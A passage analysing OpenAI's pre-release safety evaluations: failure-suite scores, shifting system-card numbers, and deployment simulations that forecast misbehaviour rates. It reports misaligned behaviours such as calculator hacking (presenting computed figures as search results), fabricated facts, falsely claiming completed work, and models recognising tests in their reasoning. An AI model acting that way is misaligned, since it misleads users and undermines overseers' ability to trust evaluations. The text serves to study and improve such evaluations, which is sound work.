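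The July gore scores show the clearest decline in these cards. Sol scored 0.708, Terra 0.600 and Luna 0.585, against 0.800 for GPT-5.5. Sol's drop was six conversations out of 65, which would be borderline on its own, but Terra's and Luna's drops were 13 and 14. OpenAI said the new models performed similarly to earlier ones except on gore. It added that the category covers only graphic or gratuitous gore, not help with violence, and that ChatGPT restricts gore further for users identified as possibly under 18. It did not describe any change to the models in response.

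In August OpenAI updated the models behind ordinary ChatGPT conversations. In the accompanying card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), Sol's scores were statistically indistinguishable from its predecessor's in every category except gore, which fell from 0.827 to 0.765, and sexual content, which fell from 0.970 to 0.914. OpenAI relied on an additional filter outside the model to stop graphic erotic material from reaching users, but the benchmark runs without such filters and so does not test this one. On a companion test with simulated users, Sol's self-harm score also fell significantly, from 0.967 to 0.901. OpenAI had not seen a matching regression in live experiments, and it launched the model while continuing to monitor and investigate the disparity.

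OpenAI was still using the suite that autumn. It reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did as well as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all its safety evaluations. Three weeks later, on 7 October, it published an update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which again has a section on challenging prompts. GPT-6 Sol declined on extremism and GPT-6 Luna on sexual content about minors, but OpenAI called both declines statistically insignificant.

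### The translation requests

In April, GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on hate, 7.5 percentage points below GPT-5.4. OpenAI marked the score with an asterisk because it had investigated and found that the lower score came from requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Its policies permit such translations.

A grader could make this mistake when a user asks for a translation of an abusive message he has received. An accurate translation contains the abuse, so a grader that looks for hateful language in the reply would mark it as unsafe but would pass a refusal. If GPT-5.4 tended to refuse these requests and GPT-5.5 answered them, the suite recorded a useful change as a regression. This is only one possible account, because OpenAI did not publish the replies or explain how GPT-5.4 had handled the same requests. The grader may also have labelled similar translations differently from one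 run to the next.

If the hate category was about as large as the extremism one, the drop came from about four conversations, which a person could read in a few minutes. A statistical test would not have found the cause. With so few conversations, the drop would not have been statistically significant, and a team relying on a test would have kept a faulty set of cases.

A team that reads only the conversations where the new model did worse can miss grading errors that favor the new model. A grader that wrongly fails translations can also wrongly pass evasive replies. Correcting only the mistakes that count against the new model will gradually make the team's models look better than they are. The team should also read some of the conversations that improved, and apply any correction to the old model's replies too.

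### Why old scores change

The two columns for GPT-5.5 in the table above come from cards published eleven weeks apart. The model's scores changed in seven of the eight categories that appear in both cards. For example, its self-harm score fell from 0.959 to 0.917 and its hate score rose from 0.868 to 1.000. OpenAI explains that its policies, graders and datasets change over time and that comparison scores come from recent versions of each model. It says readers should not generally compare scores across cards.

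Someone who ignored the warning and compared GPT-5.5's self-harm score from the April card with Sol's from the July card would conclude that the new model was 1.4 points worse. When both scores come from the July card, Sol is 2.8 points better.

OpenAI updates its models without giving them a new number, so a score for "GPT-5.5 Instant" means little without a date. In the August card, the original GPT-5.5 Instant scores 0.604 on gore, its May update 0.797 and its June update 0.827. On sexual content about minors, the same three versions score 0.829, 0.991 and 0.939.

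In other cases the test itself must have changed. By July, OpenAI had merged hate and harassment into one category to remove overlaps. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.868 on hate and 0.822 on harassment in April, so pooling the same graded replies would give a score between those two, not the 1.000 it later received. Two older models also have 1.000 in the August card. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 Instant had given hate scores of 0.904 for GPT-5.3 Instant and 0.827 for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI may have removed the translation requests, corrected the grader or dropped the harder harassment cases. Only the first two changes would have fixed a problem with the test, and the cards don't show which one OpenAI made.

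Recomputing also has to cover every model in the comparison. In the July table, the scores for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 match the April ones to three decimals in all eight categories, including the merged one. New runs would almost certainly have changed at least one of these 24 scores, so OpenAI seems to have copied them. If so, GPT-5.4's 0.943 on hate comes from the old category and Sol's 0.982 from the new one, and the difference is not evidence of progress. GPT-5.4's lead on self-harm, 0.987 to 0.945, is also doubtful, because its score seems to be copied and GPT-5.5 lost four points when OpenAI measured it again.

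A team can separate these causes if it saves the old model's replies. Suppose the old model scored 90% under the old grader and the candidate scores 88% under a stricter one. The team runs the new grader on the old model's saved replies and gets 84%. The change of grader therefore lowered the old model's score by six points, and the candidate scores four points higher than the old model under the same grader. The team then generates new replies with the version of the old model now in service. If their score differs from 84% by more than chance would explain, the model in service or its settings have changed. The team can run this second check only while the old model remains available.

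### Saturation and new cases

Two models can both pass every case in a category and still have different failure rates. With 53 cases and no failures, the 3/n rule puts the upper limit on the failure rate at nearly 6%. A model whose failure rate on such conversations had risen from 0.1% to 2% would still have a 34% chance of passing all 53.

GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all scored 1.000 on extremism in the April table, but GPT-5.5 then failed some cases. Saturated categories like this one cannot show improvement, but they remain useful for detecting large declines.

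A category loses sensitivity before the score reaches 1.000. A significant result needs at least six flips in one direction, so if the current model fails five cases or fewer, the candidate cannot show a significant improvement even if it passes everything. In July, GPT-5.5 failed about four extremism cases and no hate cases, which ruled out a significant improvement by Sol in either category, while its roughly 13 gore failures made one possible there. Collecting several replies per case would help a little, but a team that wants to measure progress in a category with so few failures needs harder conversations.

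OpenAI has responded to saturation by replacing the Standard set. For mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, it also added the tests with simulated users reported for GPT-5.4. It retired two older tests of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page are meant to take over a model, because recent models had saturated them.

The Astra card also shows that a new test set can have little room left to measure further progress by the day it is published. OpenAI had attacker models write prompts to defeat the safeguards of its earlier models. On the prompts about high-risk biology, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a safe answer 5.8% of the time and Astra 97.3%. OpenAI notes that older models are expected to score low on prompts designed to defeat them. Astra scored above 90% in all five categories. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce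 training data, which makes it less likely that Astra scored well only because it had trained on similar prompts.

A case should be removed from the suite when its label is wrong (as with the translations), when the policy behind it has changed, or when it duplicates another case. A case that every recent model passes can be moved to the regression set instead. OpenAI keeps attacks from earlier testing periods to check for regressions, and found no material ones when it reran the attacks on Astra.

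New cases should come from recent failures, but adding them lowers the score even if no model has changed. Suppose the current model passes 190 of 200 cases. The team removes 100 that it always passes and adds 100 recent failures, of which it passes 30 on a fresh run. The model's score drops from 95% to 60%. To keep the record of scores interpretable, the team should number each edition of the suite and run both the current model and the candidate on the old and new editions when it switches. It should also collect failures from more than one model.

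## OpenAI's replay of ordinary traffic before release

A failure suite shows how a candidate model handles difficult conversations, but not how often it will misbehave in ordinary use. To estimate that, OpenAI uses a different kind of replay called deployment simulation. OpenAI randomly draws a representative sample of recent conversations, whether or not anything went wrong in them, and the candidate model writes a new reply in each one. If graders find a certain fault in 30 of 100,000 replies, OpenAI forecasts a production rate (the rate of that fault in real use after release) of about 30 per 100,000.

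OpenAI researchers Marcus Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll wrote about tests of this kind in a December 2025 blog post, *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*. "Evaluation awareness" is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In April 2026 OpenAI still claimed only that its earlier research had been able to predict whether misbehaviour would increase very significantly. In their 2026 paper, Williams and colleagues use a slightly refined version of the post's categories of misaligned behaviour and try to forecast the actual rates.

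### From old conversations to a forecast

The procedure has five steps. The team first draws user messages at random from the recent traffic of one product, such as ChatGPT. Every eligible message is equally likely to be chosen, so a conversation with twenty user messages is twenty times as likely to supply a given test case as a conversation with one. The team keeps the conversation up to and including the chosen message as the prefix and discards the rest. If the houseplant conversation came up, there would be only a one-in-five chance that the cut fell just before the first bad reply.

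Next, the candidate model writes one reply to each prefix in an environment that imitates the live product as closely as possible. An automated audit then searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.

In the fourth step, the team adds any important discoveries to its list of categories and finalizes the grader's instructions for each category. It then calculates the share of replies that the grader flags and uses that share as the forecast. Finalizing the instructions first prevents the team from adjusting them later, when it can see which wording would make the forecast look good.

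After release, the team runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model. It checks whether the list of categories missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction (the directional accuracy), and how close the predicted rates were to the actual ones. Williams and colleagues treat accurate rates as the most ambitious of the three goals, because a team can predict the direction of a change correctly and still be badly wrong about its size.

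When the same grader is used before and after release, its mistakes can affect both measurements, so a forecast can match the outcome even when both are wrong. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 20 of every 100,000 acceptable replies, and the real failure rate is 5 per 100,000. The forecast and the outcome will both be about 25 per 100,000, even though four-fifths of the flags are wrong. OpenAI had validated the graders for its system cards, but Williams and colleagues caution that the reported rates come from graders that may be imperfect. OpenAI later acknowledged that its grader for the fabricated-facts category was known to have lower precision.

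The graders were copies of GPT-5 Thinking. For misaligned behaviour, they also read the candidate's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They need it to identify fabricated facts, a category that covers statements the model presents as true although its reasoning indicates otherwise. If future models reason less openly, the graders will miss some of these cases, and the measured rate will fall even if the models are no more honest.

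### Whose conversations

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with the Thinking models of the GPT-5 series. Roughly 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from two weeks of GPT-5.4 traffic in March 2026. GPT-5 was the starting point, so the study had three later models to forecast. With 20 categories for each, it produced 60 forecasts to compare with outcomes.

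Eleven of the categories cover disallowed content, such as harassment, extremism and encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the other nine cover dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search or promising to keep working in the background. None covers flattery as such. A grader might have counted the praise for the houseplant plan as concealing uncertainty, but otherwise only the audit for new misbehaviour could have caught it.

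Williams and colleagues excluded Temporary Chats and conversations from enterprise accounts, OpenAI employees and users who had not agreed to this use of their data. They also excluded all traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and from the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their products. They left out any conversation with a file attached because their software could not process it. For its July 2026 forecasts, OpenAI excluded conversations that included media other than text.

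Much of ChatGPT's use therefore went untested. The replay would not have detected a model that invented clauses when summarising an uploaded contract, or one that behaved badly only under the system prompt of another company's product. People who withhold their data or open a Temporary Chat may also discuss more sensitive matters than other users do, but OpenAI cannot tell from the remaining sample. The published outcomes of the check after release come from the same filtered traffic, so a forecast that matches them could still be wrong for ChatGPT as a whole.

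Removing personal details can also distort the results. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 in April, fabricated facts appeared to increase. OpenAI suspected that its de-identification software was causing false positives, possibly more for one model than for the other.

### How close the forecasts came

Across the 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, on which a rise from 1 to 10 per 100,000 counts as much as a rise from 10 to 100. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, gives a median error of 1.5×, which for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big.

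The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some misbehaviour is always far more common than other misbehaviour. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the forecasts have a log-scale correlation of about 0.88 with the later rates, but GPT-5.2's old rates, carried over unchanged, have one of about 0.87. The errors in individual categories are more informative. These are some of them, in flagged replies per 100,000:

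| Category | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Realised rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealing uncertainty | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4× too high |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 281.2 | 259.1 | 1.1× too high |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | almost none |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× too low |
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2× too low |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7× too low |
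| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | none |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 15.4 | 34.5 | 2.2× too low |
| Emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× too low |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× too low |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5× too low |

Of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, 15 were within a factor of two of the actual rate. The other five were too low. Underestimates are worse for a release decision because they let problems reach users, while overestimates may delay a launch or prompt unnecessary work.

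OpenAI's announcement describes the GPT-5.4 predictions as pre-registered, meaning that the team filed them publicly before it knew the outcome. Williams and colleagues filed a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed a revised set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts in the table come from the revised set, which did not exist when OpenAI decided to release the model. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

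### Two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the live product, or because people's conversations have changed since the team collected its sample. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's conversations, as in a real forecast, and also on conversations that GPT-5.4 later had with users.

Let r be GPT-5.4's real rate for some misbehaviour, a its simulated rate on its own conversations, and b its simulated rate on GPT-5.2's. Then

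b/r = (a/r) × (b/a)

The ratio a/r compares the simulation with reality on the same traffic, so it isolates the error due to the environment. The ratio b/a keeps the model and the environment fixed and changes only the prefixes. The two effects can cancel out, making the forecast correct by luck, as when the simulation halves a rate and the older conversations double it.

The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5×, instead of 21×. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they ran the models on different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they say they have since addressed. Tools are harder to reproduce because a web search or file operation depends on things outside the conversation that may have changed.

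OpenAI repeated the check in July by rerunning GPT-5.5 on its own conversations. The median gap between simulated and real rates was 1.2× for disallowed content, and most of the gaps were small enough to be due to chance. For misaligned behaviour, the median gap was 1.5×, and several gaps were too large to be due to chance.

The error from older prefixes was smaller but is harder to eliminate. The GPT-5.2 conversations ended on 31 January, about six weeks before the first GPT-5.4 conversations in the comparison, and usage can shift in that time because of holidays, news or new features. When Williams and colleagues tracked the rates weekly, they found that the rates typically varied more under a single model than they changed from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI also edits system prompts during a deployment, so not all of the weekly variation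 comes from users. A practical response is to sample from the most recent traffic. Williams and colleagues used a long window for its wider coverage, but later thought that recent data might have been the better choice.

Recent data would not show how users will adapt to the new model. If a model is the first that can plan a whole holiday, few users will have asked its predecessor to plan one. All the study's forecasts were for successive models in one series, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

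### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 introduced a habit that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had performed a search. If a user asked what a loan would cost each month, for example, the model might calculate the figure in the browser tool and present it as something it had looked up. The figure may well be right, but the user gets a false idea of where it came from. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns behaviour that scores well in training without doing what the training was meant to encourage.

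A test suite built from earlier models' failures would have missed the habit, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. A random sample of GPT-5's conversations included many where the habit could arise, even though GPT-5 had not behaved that way. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1 reply to those conversations, ran their automated audit on the replies, and found that the audit would have exposed the habit before release.

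This is a single, retrospective success. OpenAI already knew about calculator hacking by then, and it was easy to detect because it occurred in GPT-5.1 at a higher rate than any other misaligned behaviour in the study. Williams and colleagues call the result limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity.

OpenAI also audited real GPT-5.4 conversations after release, found no new type of misbehaviour, and concluded that none occurred at a rate of about 0.003% or more. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times on average in 700,000 conversations, and would have a 99.5% chance of appearing at least ten times. But the conclusion depends on the audit never missing a behaviour that appears at least ten times. Detecting a far more common habit in GPT-5.1 is weak evidence that the audit would catch one this rare.

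Even after OpenAI knew what to look for, it misjudged how common the habit would be. GPT-5.2's rate was 11.0 per 100,000 replies. OpenAI forecast a rate of 1.7 for GPT-5.4, a fall of 85%, but the actual rate was 35.2, more than three times GPT-5.2's. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If the team replayed all of the roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, a forecast of 1.7 corresponds to about three flagged replies, and a count of three is compatible with a true simulated rate of up to about 4.4 per 100,000, still far below 35.2.

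The older prefixes can account for a factor of 2.5 at most, so the environment must have lowered the rate at least eightfold. This is plausible because the habit consists of misusing a tool. If the simulation's browser tool is set up even slightly differently from ChatGPT's, the model may use it much less often and so have few chances to misuse it.

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol showed no calculator hacking. Training may have removed the behavior, but the earlier simulation had also shown almost none in GPT-5.4, and the real rate was about 21 times the forecast. OpenAI had revised the simulation by July, so it may not have underestimated the rate again, but only Sol's real conversations could confirm that.

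### Whether models notice the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey of the evidence, lists making tests resemble real deployment as a possible remedy. Replayed conversations should have an advantage here because real people wrote the user's side.

Williams and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.2. They collected transcripts of its real conversations, its simulated conversations and its work on conventional tests, including mathematics problems, coding tasks and scenarios designed to elicit deception. Separate runs of GPT-5.2 then classified each transcript as ordinary use or an evaluation. They labeled 5.38% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones as evaluations, compared with 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of conventional tests.

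The conventional tests were recognizable by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file named "solution.py". Most of the real conversations that the detector misclassified as tests involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

A model can spot a test when asked without thinking about it unprompted, so OpenAI also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning. The model reasoned about how someone might grade or monitor it, which OpenAI calls metagaming, in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of the alignment tests, which are designed to reveal deception or cheating. It explicitly mentioned being in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of the alignment tests. On all three measures, the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones.

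These results do not show an advantage over failure suites, because the conventional tests in the comparison were mostly synthetic or handwritten, while a failure suite such as OpenAI's Challenging Prompts also consists of real conversations. OpenAI's announcement says that its tests drawn from production traffic don't have this problem. The experiment also had GPT-5.2 continue its own conversations, whereas in a real forecast the candidate continues an older model's. It therefore did not test whether replies in an unfamiliar style could be a clue that something is unusual.

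Results for newer models are less reassuring. In September 2026, OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra to replay its employees' coding sessions and found signs of evaluation awareness in the model's reasoning in 9.6% of them. The rate was 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original sessions. Several models had produced the originals, so part of the difference may be that Astra suspects a test more readily, even in real use. OpenAI also compared Astra and Sol on just the tasks where neither model's reasoning showed evaluation awareness. Astra received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol on these tasks, close to the 53% reduction across all tasks. This makes it less likely that Astra did better only because it had noticed the test, though a model can suspect a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

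### Failures too rare to appear

Rare failures are about as rare in a random sample as in the traffic it is drawn from. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of including it. In a service that handled 100 million conversations a day, it would happen about ten times daily.

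They propose sampling some kinds of conversation more heavily and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose the failure occurs only in conversations about dangerous chemicals, which make up 1% of traffic, and the model fails in 1 of every 100,000 of them. Among a million randomly chosen conversations, 10,000 are about dangerous chemicals, and the expected number of failures is 0.1. If the team takes all million conversations from that 1% instead, it can expect ten failures. Multiplying the measured rate by 1% then gives the overall rate of one in 10 million.

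The correction works because the team knows what share of ordinary traffic the oversampled group represents. A failure suite also oversamples difficult conversations, but without known shares, nobody can convert its score into a production rate. But weighted sampling depends on someone guessing where the failures will be. If the model also fails in conversations about gardening, a sample of only conversations about chemicals will miss it. Weighting also doesn't help when a failure depends on a new ability that nobody used in the old conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend continuing to run other tests for rare, severe failures.

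### A version for outsiders

People outside OpenAI cannot access ChatGPT's traffic, so Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its participants received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their anonymised chats. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote new replies in 100,000 of these conversations.

The results correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower production rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The average error in the rates was 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for recent private data. Outsiders normally cannot see a model's reasoning. Graders without access to it had a somewhat larger average error on misaligned behaviour (3.1× instead of 2.5×), but the difference was not statistically significant.

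Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the experiment to five OpenAI models. On WildChat prompts, GPT-5.1 did calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use, even though none of the models in the original conversations could have had that behavior. Errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely connected with agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) as in the other categories. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting, so the data contain little material for testing. An outside auditor could use WildChat to look for common faults in a chatbot, but would learn much less about an agent.

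### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has since published forecasts in its system cards, but checking them after release has been difficult. In April 2026 it forecast that graders would flag about 56 of every 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies for harassment. It warned that the method was still experimental and that some estimates had significant biases. By July it had changed the simulation so much that it considered it infeasible to compare these forecasts fairly with GPT-5.5's real rates. It promised to prioritize making such comparisons possible in future cards.

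In the July card, OpenAI forecast a harassment rate of 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, less than a sixth of the April figure for GPT-5.5. But the same card's simulations showed no significant difference in harassment between the two models, so most of the apparent fall must come from changes in how OpenAI measures it.

To avoid this problem, OpenAI based its July predictions on comparing two simulations, in which GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each replied to GPT-5.5's conversations. A bias that affects both models equally then cancels out. OpenAI predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that disallowed mental health responses would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. Among the misaligned behaviours, it predicted about 30% fewer false claims of completed work and 10% less concealed uncertainty. It used a 10% significance level without correcting for the number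 of categories, so ten unchanged categories would produce one false alarm on average. OpenAI judged that the increase in sexual content did not materially change the model's overall risk, and released the model.

The same card does compare one forecast with actual use. A simulation of coding work inside OpenAI predicted that seriously unwanted actions would be more frequent with Sol than with GPT-5.5, and monitoring of employees' use showed an increase of similar size. The card reports this agreement in a single sentence.

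A team that expects to keep improving its simulation can still check its forecasts. If only the grader has changed, the team can regrade the saved replies, as with a failure suite. If the environment has changed too, the team has to keep the old environment running long enough to replay the released model's own conversations in it. This would show how much of the forecast error came from the old environment.

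## Which kind of replay predicted behaviour after release

Deployment simulation needs hundreds of thousands of replies, far more than a failure suite, so developers need to know whether it predicts misbehaviour better. Williams and colleagues compared the two methods on the same releases, using OpenAI's Challenging Prompts as the failure suite. Their study appears to be the only published test of a failure suite against misbehaviour measured after release, and it comes from OpenAI, which built both methods.

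The comparison covers the nine categories of disallowed content for which Challenging Prompts has scores, and three model changes: GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. In each of the 27 cases, both methods predict whether the production rate will rise or fall. The suite predicts a rise if the new model fails a larger share of the prompts than the old one, however small the difference. The simulation predicts a rise if the new model's simulated rate is higher than the old one's. Williams and colleagues then ran the graders on real conversations to find out whether the rate had risen or fallen.

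Over all 27 cases, the suite predicted 16 directions correctly and the simulation 20. Some of the real changes were so small that their direction means little. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, for example, the self-harm rate went from 5.6 to 5.5 flagged replies per 100,000, and both methods were marked wrong for predicting a rise. Williams and colleagues therefore concentrate on the 13 cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The suite was right in 7 of these (54%) and the simulation in 12 (92%). The real and simulated rates below are per 100,000 replies:

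| GPT versions | Category | Real rate | Suite failures | Simulated rate | Correct method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 → 5.1 | Extremism | 0.1 → 2.0 | 0% → 0% | 0.7 → 1.3 | Simulation |
| 5 → 5.1 | Sexual, minors | 2.4 → 9.4 | 0.9% → 8.7% | 3.0 → 4.6 | Both |
| 5 → 5.1 | Hate | 11.4 → 38.0 | 11.7% → 15.9% | 12.2 → 20.2 | Both |
| 5 → 5.1 | Harassment | 32.0 → 70.4 | 24.1% → 29.4% | 27.5 → 38.6 | Both |
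| 5 → 5.1 | Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 → 19.7 | 1.8% → 4.1% | 26.1 → 14.3 | Simulation |
| 5.1 → 5.2 | Extremism | 2.0 → 0.8 | 0% → 0% | 1.9 → 1.3 | Simulation |
| 5.1 → 5.2 | Hate | 38.0 → 17.8 | 15.9% → 2.1% | 37.9 → 27.6 | Both |
| 5.1 → 5.2 | Nonviolent wrongdoing | 23.6 → 13.2 | 16.3% → 7.7% | 30.4 → 22.3 | Both |
| 5.1 → 5.2 | Sexual content | 53.0 → 88.7 | 6.6% → 3.9% | 56.2 → 37.8 | Neither |
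| 5.2 → 5.4 | Extremism | 0.8 → 4.6 | 0% → 0% | 0.8 → 1.3 | Simulation |
| 5.2 → 5.4 | Hate | 17.8 → 39.0 | 2.1% → 5.7% | 14.3 → 25.1 | Both |
| 5.2 → 5.4 | Sexual, minors | 7.2 → 12.3 | 0.9% → 3.4% | 7.3 → 7.9 | Both |
| 5.2 → 5.4 | Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 → 15.9 | 2.1% → 2.9% | 26.2 → 15.9 | Simulation |

### Regressions and false alarms

Williams and colleagues do not report separate results for regressions, but readers can count them from the table. Of the 13 real changes, 8 were regressions (rises), of which the suite predicted 5 and the simulation 7. The other 5 were falls, of which the suite predicted 2 and the simulation all 5. Across all 27 cases, each method predicted 9 of the 14 rises, so the simulation's lead comes entirely from the falls, of which it predicted 11 of 13 and the suite 7.

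The study credits the suite with predicting a regression on hate. GPT-5.2 failed 2.1% of the suite's hate conversations and GPT-5.4 failed 5.7%. After release, the real rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0 per 100,000. OpenAI had the same scores but did not treat them as showing a regression. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) published them at release and described the new model as generally on par with GPT-5.2. The only changes it called statistically significant were improvements, on nonviolent crime and self-harm.

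The suite gave a false alarm about violent wrongdoing. GPT-5.1 failed 4.1% of those conversations, up from 1.8% for GPT-5, while the rate in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7. A team that relied on the suite might have delayed the release to fix a problem that was becoming rarer. The suite gave the same false alarm for GPT-5.4. Perhaps the new models handled ordinary requests about violence better and the suite's difficult conversations worse, but Williams and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

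Both methods missed the rise in sexual content with GPT-5.2. When GPT-5.2 replied to GPT-5.1's conversations, its simulated rate was 37.8 per 100,000. On its own conversations, the simulated rate was 100.3, reasonably close to the real 88.7. This suggests the conversations had changed. If so, even a fully realistic replay of GPT-5.1's conversations could not have revealed the rise. The largest errors in the GPT-5.4 forecasts, by contrast, came from the simulated environment.

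### How much 13 cases can show

Three of the suite's six errors were in extremism. All four models passed every extremism conversation in the suite, so it predicted no change each time, and Williams and colleagues counted each tie as wrong. This is reasonable, because a category that every model passes can't warn of a rise, and GPT-5.4's real rate was more than five times GPT-5.2's. But these errors don't show how well the suite predicts changes in categories where it still finds failures. Without extremism, the suite was right in 7 of 10 cases and the simulation in 9. Both predicted the same 5 of the 6 remaining rises, and the suite did worse only because it gave two false alarms about violent wrongdoing.

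The simulation's correct predictions on extremism also depend on very few replies. If each simulation covered about 200,000 conversations, the rates in the table correspond to the number of flagged replies going from one to two, from three to two, and from one to two. One reply more or less would have turned any of these correct predictions into a tie.

The two methods gave different verdicts in 5 of the 13 cases, and the simulation was right in all 5. By the coin-toss test used earlier for flipped cases, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 6.25% of the time. Over all 27 cases, the simulation alone was right in 6 and the suite alone in 2, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 29% of the time.

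Even these figures overstate the evidence because the cases are related. Apart from extremism, the suite predicted a rise in every category for GPT-5.1 and a fall in every category for GPT-5.2. The simulation predicted nine falls for GPT-5.2. If a model has become stricter overall, nine correct predictions may reflect a single change. The suite's score of 7 out of 13 is also low, since always predicting a rise would have scored 8.

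The graders' labels also determine which prediction counts as correct. A consistent grading error therefore makes the simulation look more accurate relative to the suite, because the suite contains a different mix of conversations.

The suite's record also depends on which scores are used. Williams and colleagues took the scores for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from the March 2026 card. OpenAI's April card revised GPT-5.2's failure rate from 2.1% to 7.3% on hate and from 0.9% to 5.2% on sexual content about minors, but left GPT-5.4's rates at 5.7% and 3.4%. With the April scores, the suite would have predicted improvements in both categories, and its predictions would have been wrong for all four of GPT-5.4's large changes. All nine of GPT-5.4's scores are the same in both cards, although most of GPT-5.2's changed, so one of the cards may be comparing scores from different editions of the test.

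The simulation's accuracy also depends on the version. Its correct predictions for GPT-5.4 come from the pipeline that OpenAI improved after release. OpenAI had published earlier simulated rates in the March card as a pilot. Those rates fell from 27.1 to 20.1 per 100,000 for hate and from 7.2 to 5.0 for sexual content about minors, and rose from 19.8 to 22.9 for violent wrongdoing. The actual rates all moved in the opposite direction. Of GPT-5.4's four large changes, the pilot got the direction right only for extremism, while the suite got two right. Across all nine categories, the pilot got four right and the suite seven.

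This comparison may be unfair to the simulation. OpenAI labels the GPT-5.4 column as resampled but not the GPT-5.2 column, so the table may compare simulated rates for the new model with real rates for the old one. Any bias in the simulation would then look like a change between models. OpenAI also presented the pilot as a check for very large increases. Still, these were the simulated figures that readers had at release, and they did not indicate that the hate rate would double.

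Accounts of the study tend to leave out that it had only 13 cases. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail before launch* repeats the 92% and 54% without that number, and describes the failure suite simply as standard tests. In a forum post about their paper, Williams and colleagues attribute both percentages to their GPT-5.4 study, although only 4 of the 13 cases concern that model. For GPT-5.4 alone, the results were 4 of 4 and 2 of 4.

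No outside group appears to have repeated the comparison. Doing so would require the suite's conversations and the real rates of misbehaviour for several models, and OpenAI keeps the conversations private.

### Turning suite scores into rates

Williams and colleagues also tested whether suite scores could predict the production rate itself. The suite's failure rates are far higher than those in ordinary use, so they needed a conversion. For each category they fitted

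log(production rate) = α × log(suite failure rate) + β

to the results for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then inserted GPT-5.4's suite failure rate. The slope α determines how strongly the forecast responds to the suite. With a slope of 1, doubling the suite's failures doubles the forecast, and with a slope of 0 the suite has no effect. Zero has no logarithm, so they smoothed each rate by adding half a failure to the count and one to the number of cases.

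Each line has two unknowns, estimated from only three points. Repeating the calculation with the published, rounded figures gives a slope of about 0.16 for hate, so doubling the suite failures raises the forecast by only about 12%. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 18.6 per 100,000, less than half the actual rate of 39.0.

For violent wrongdoing and sexual content, the slope is negative, so a worse suite score lowers the forecast. GPT-5.4 failed more of the suite's sexual conversations than GPT-5.2 had, which correctly suggested that the real rate would rise. It rose from 88.7 for GPT-5.2 to 110.2 for GPT-5.4, but the conversion produced a forecast of 53.9.

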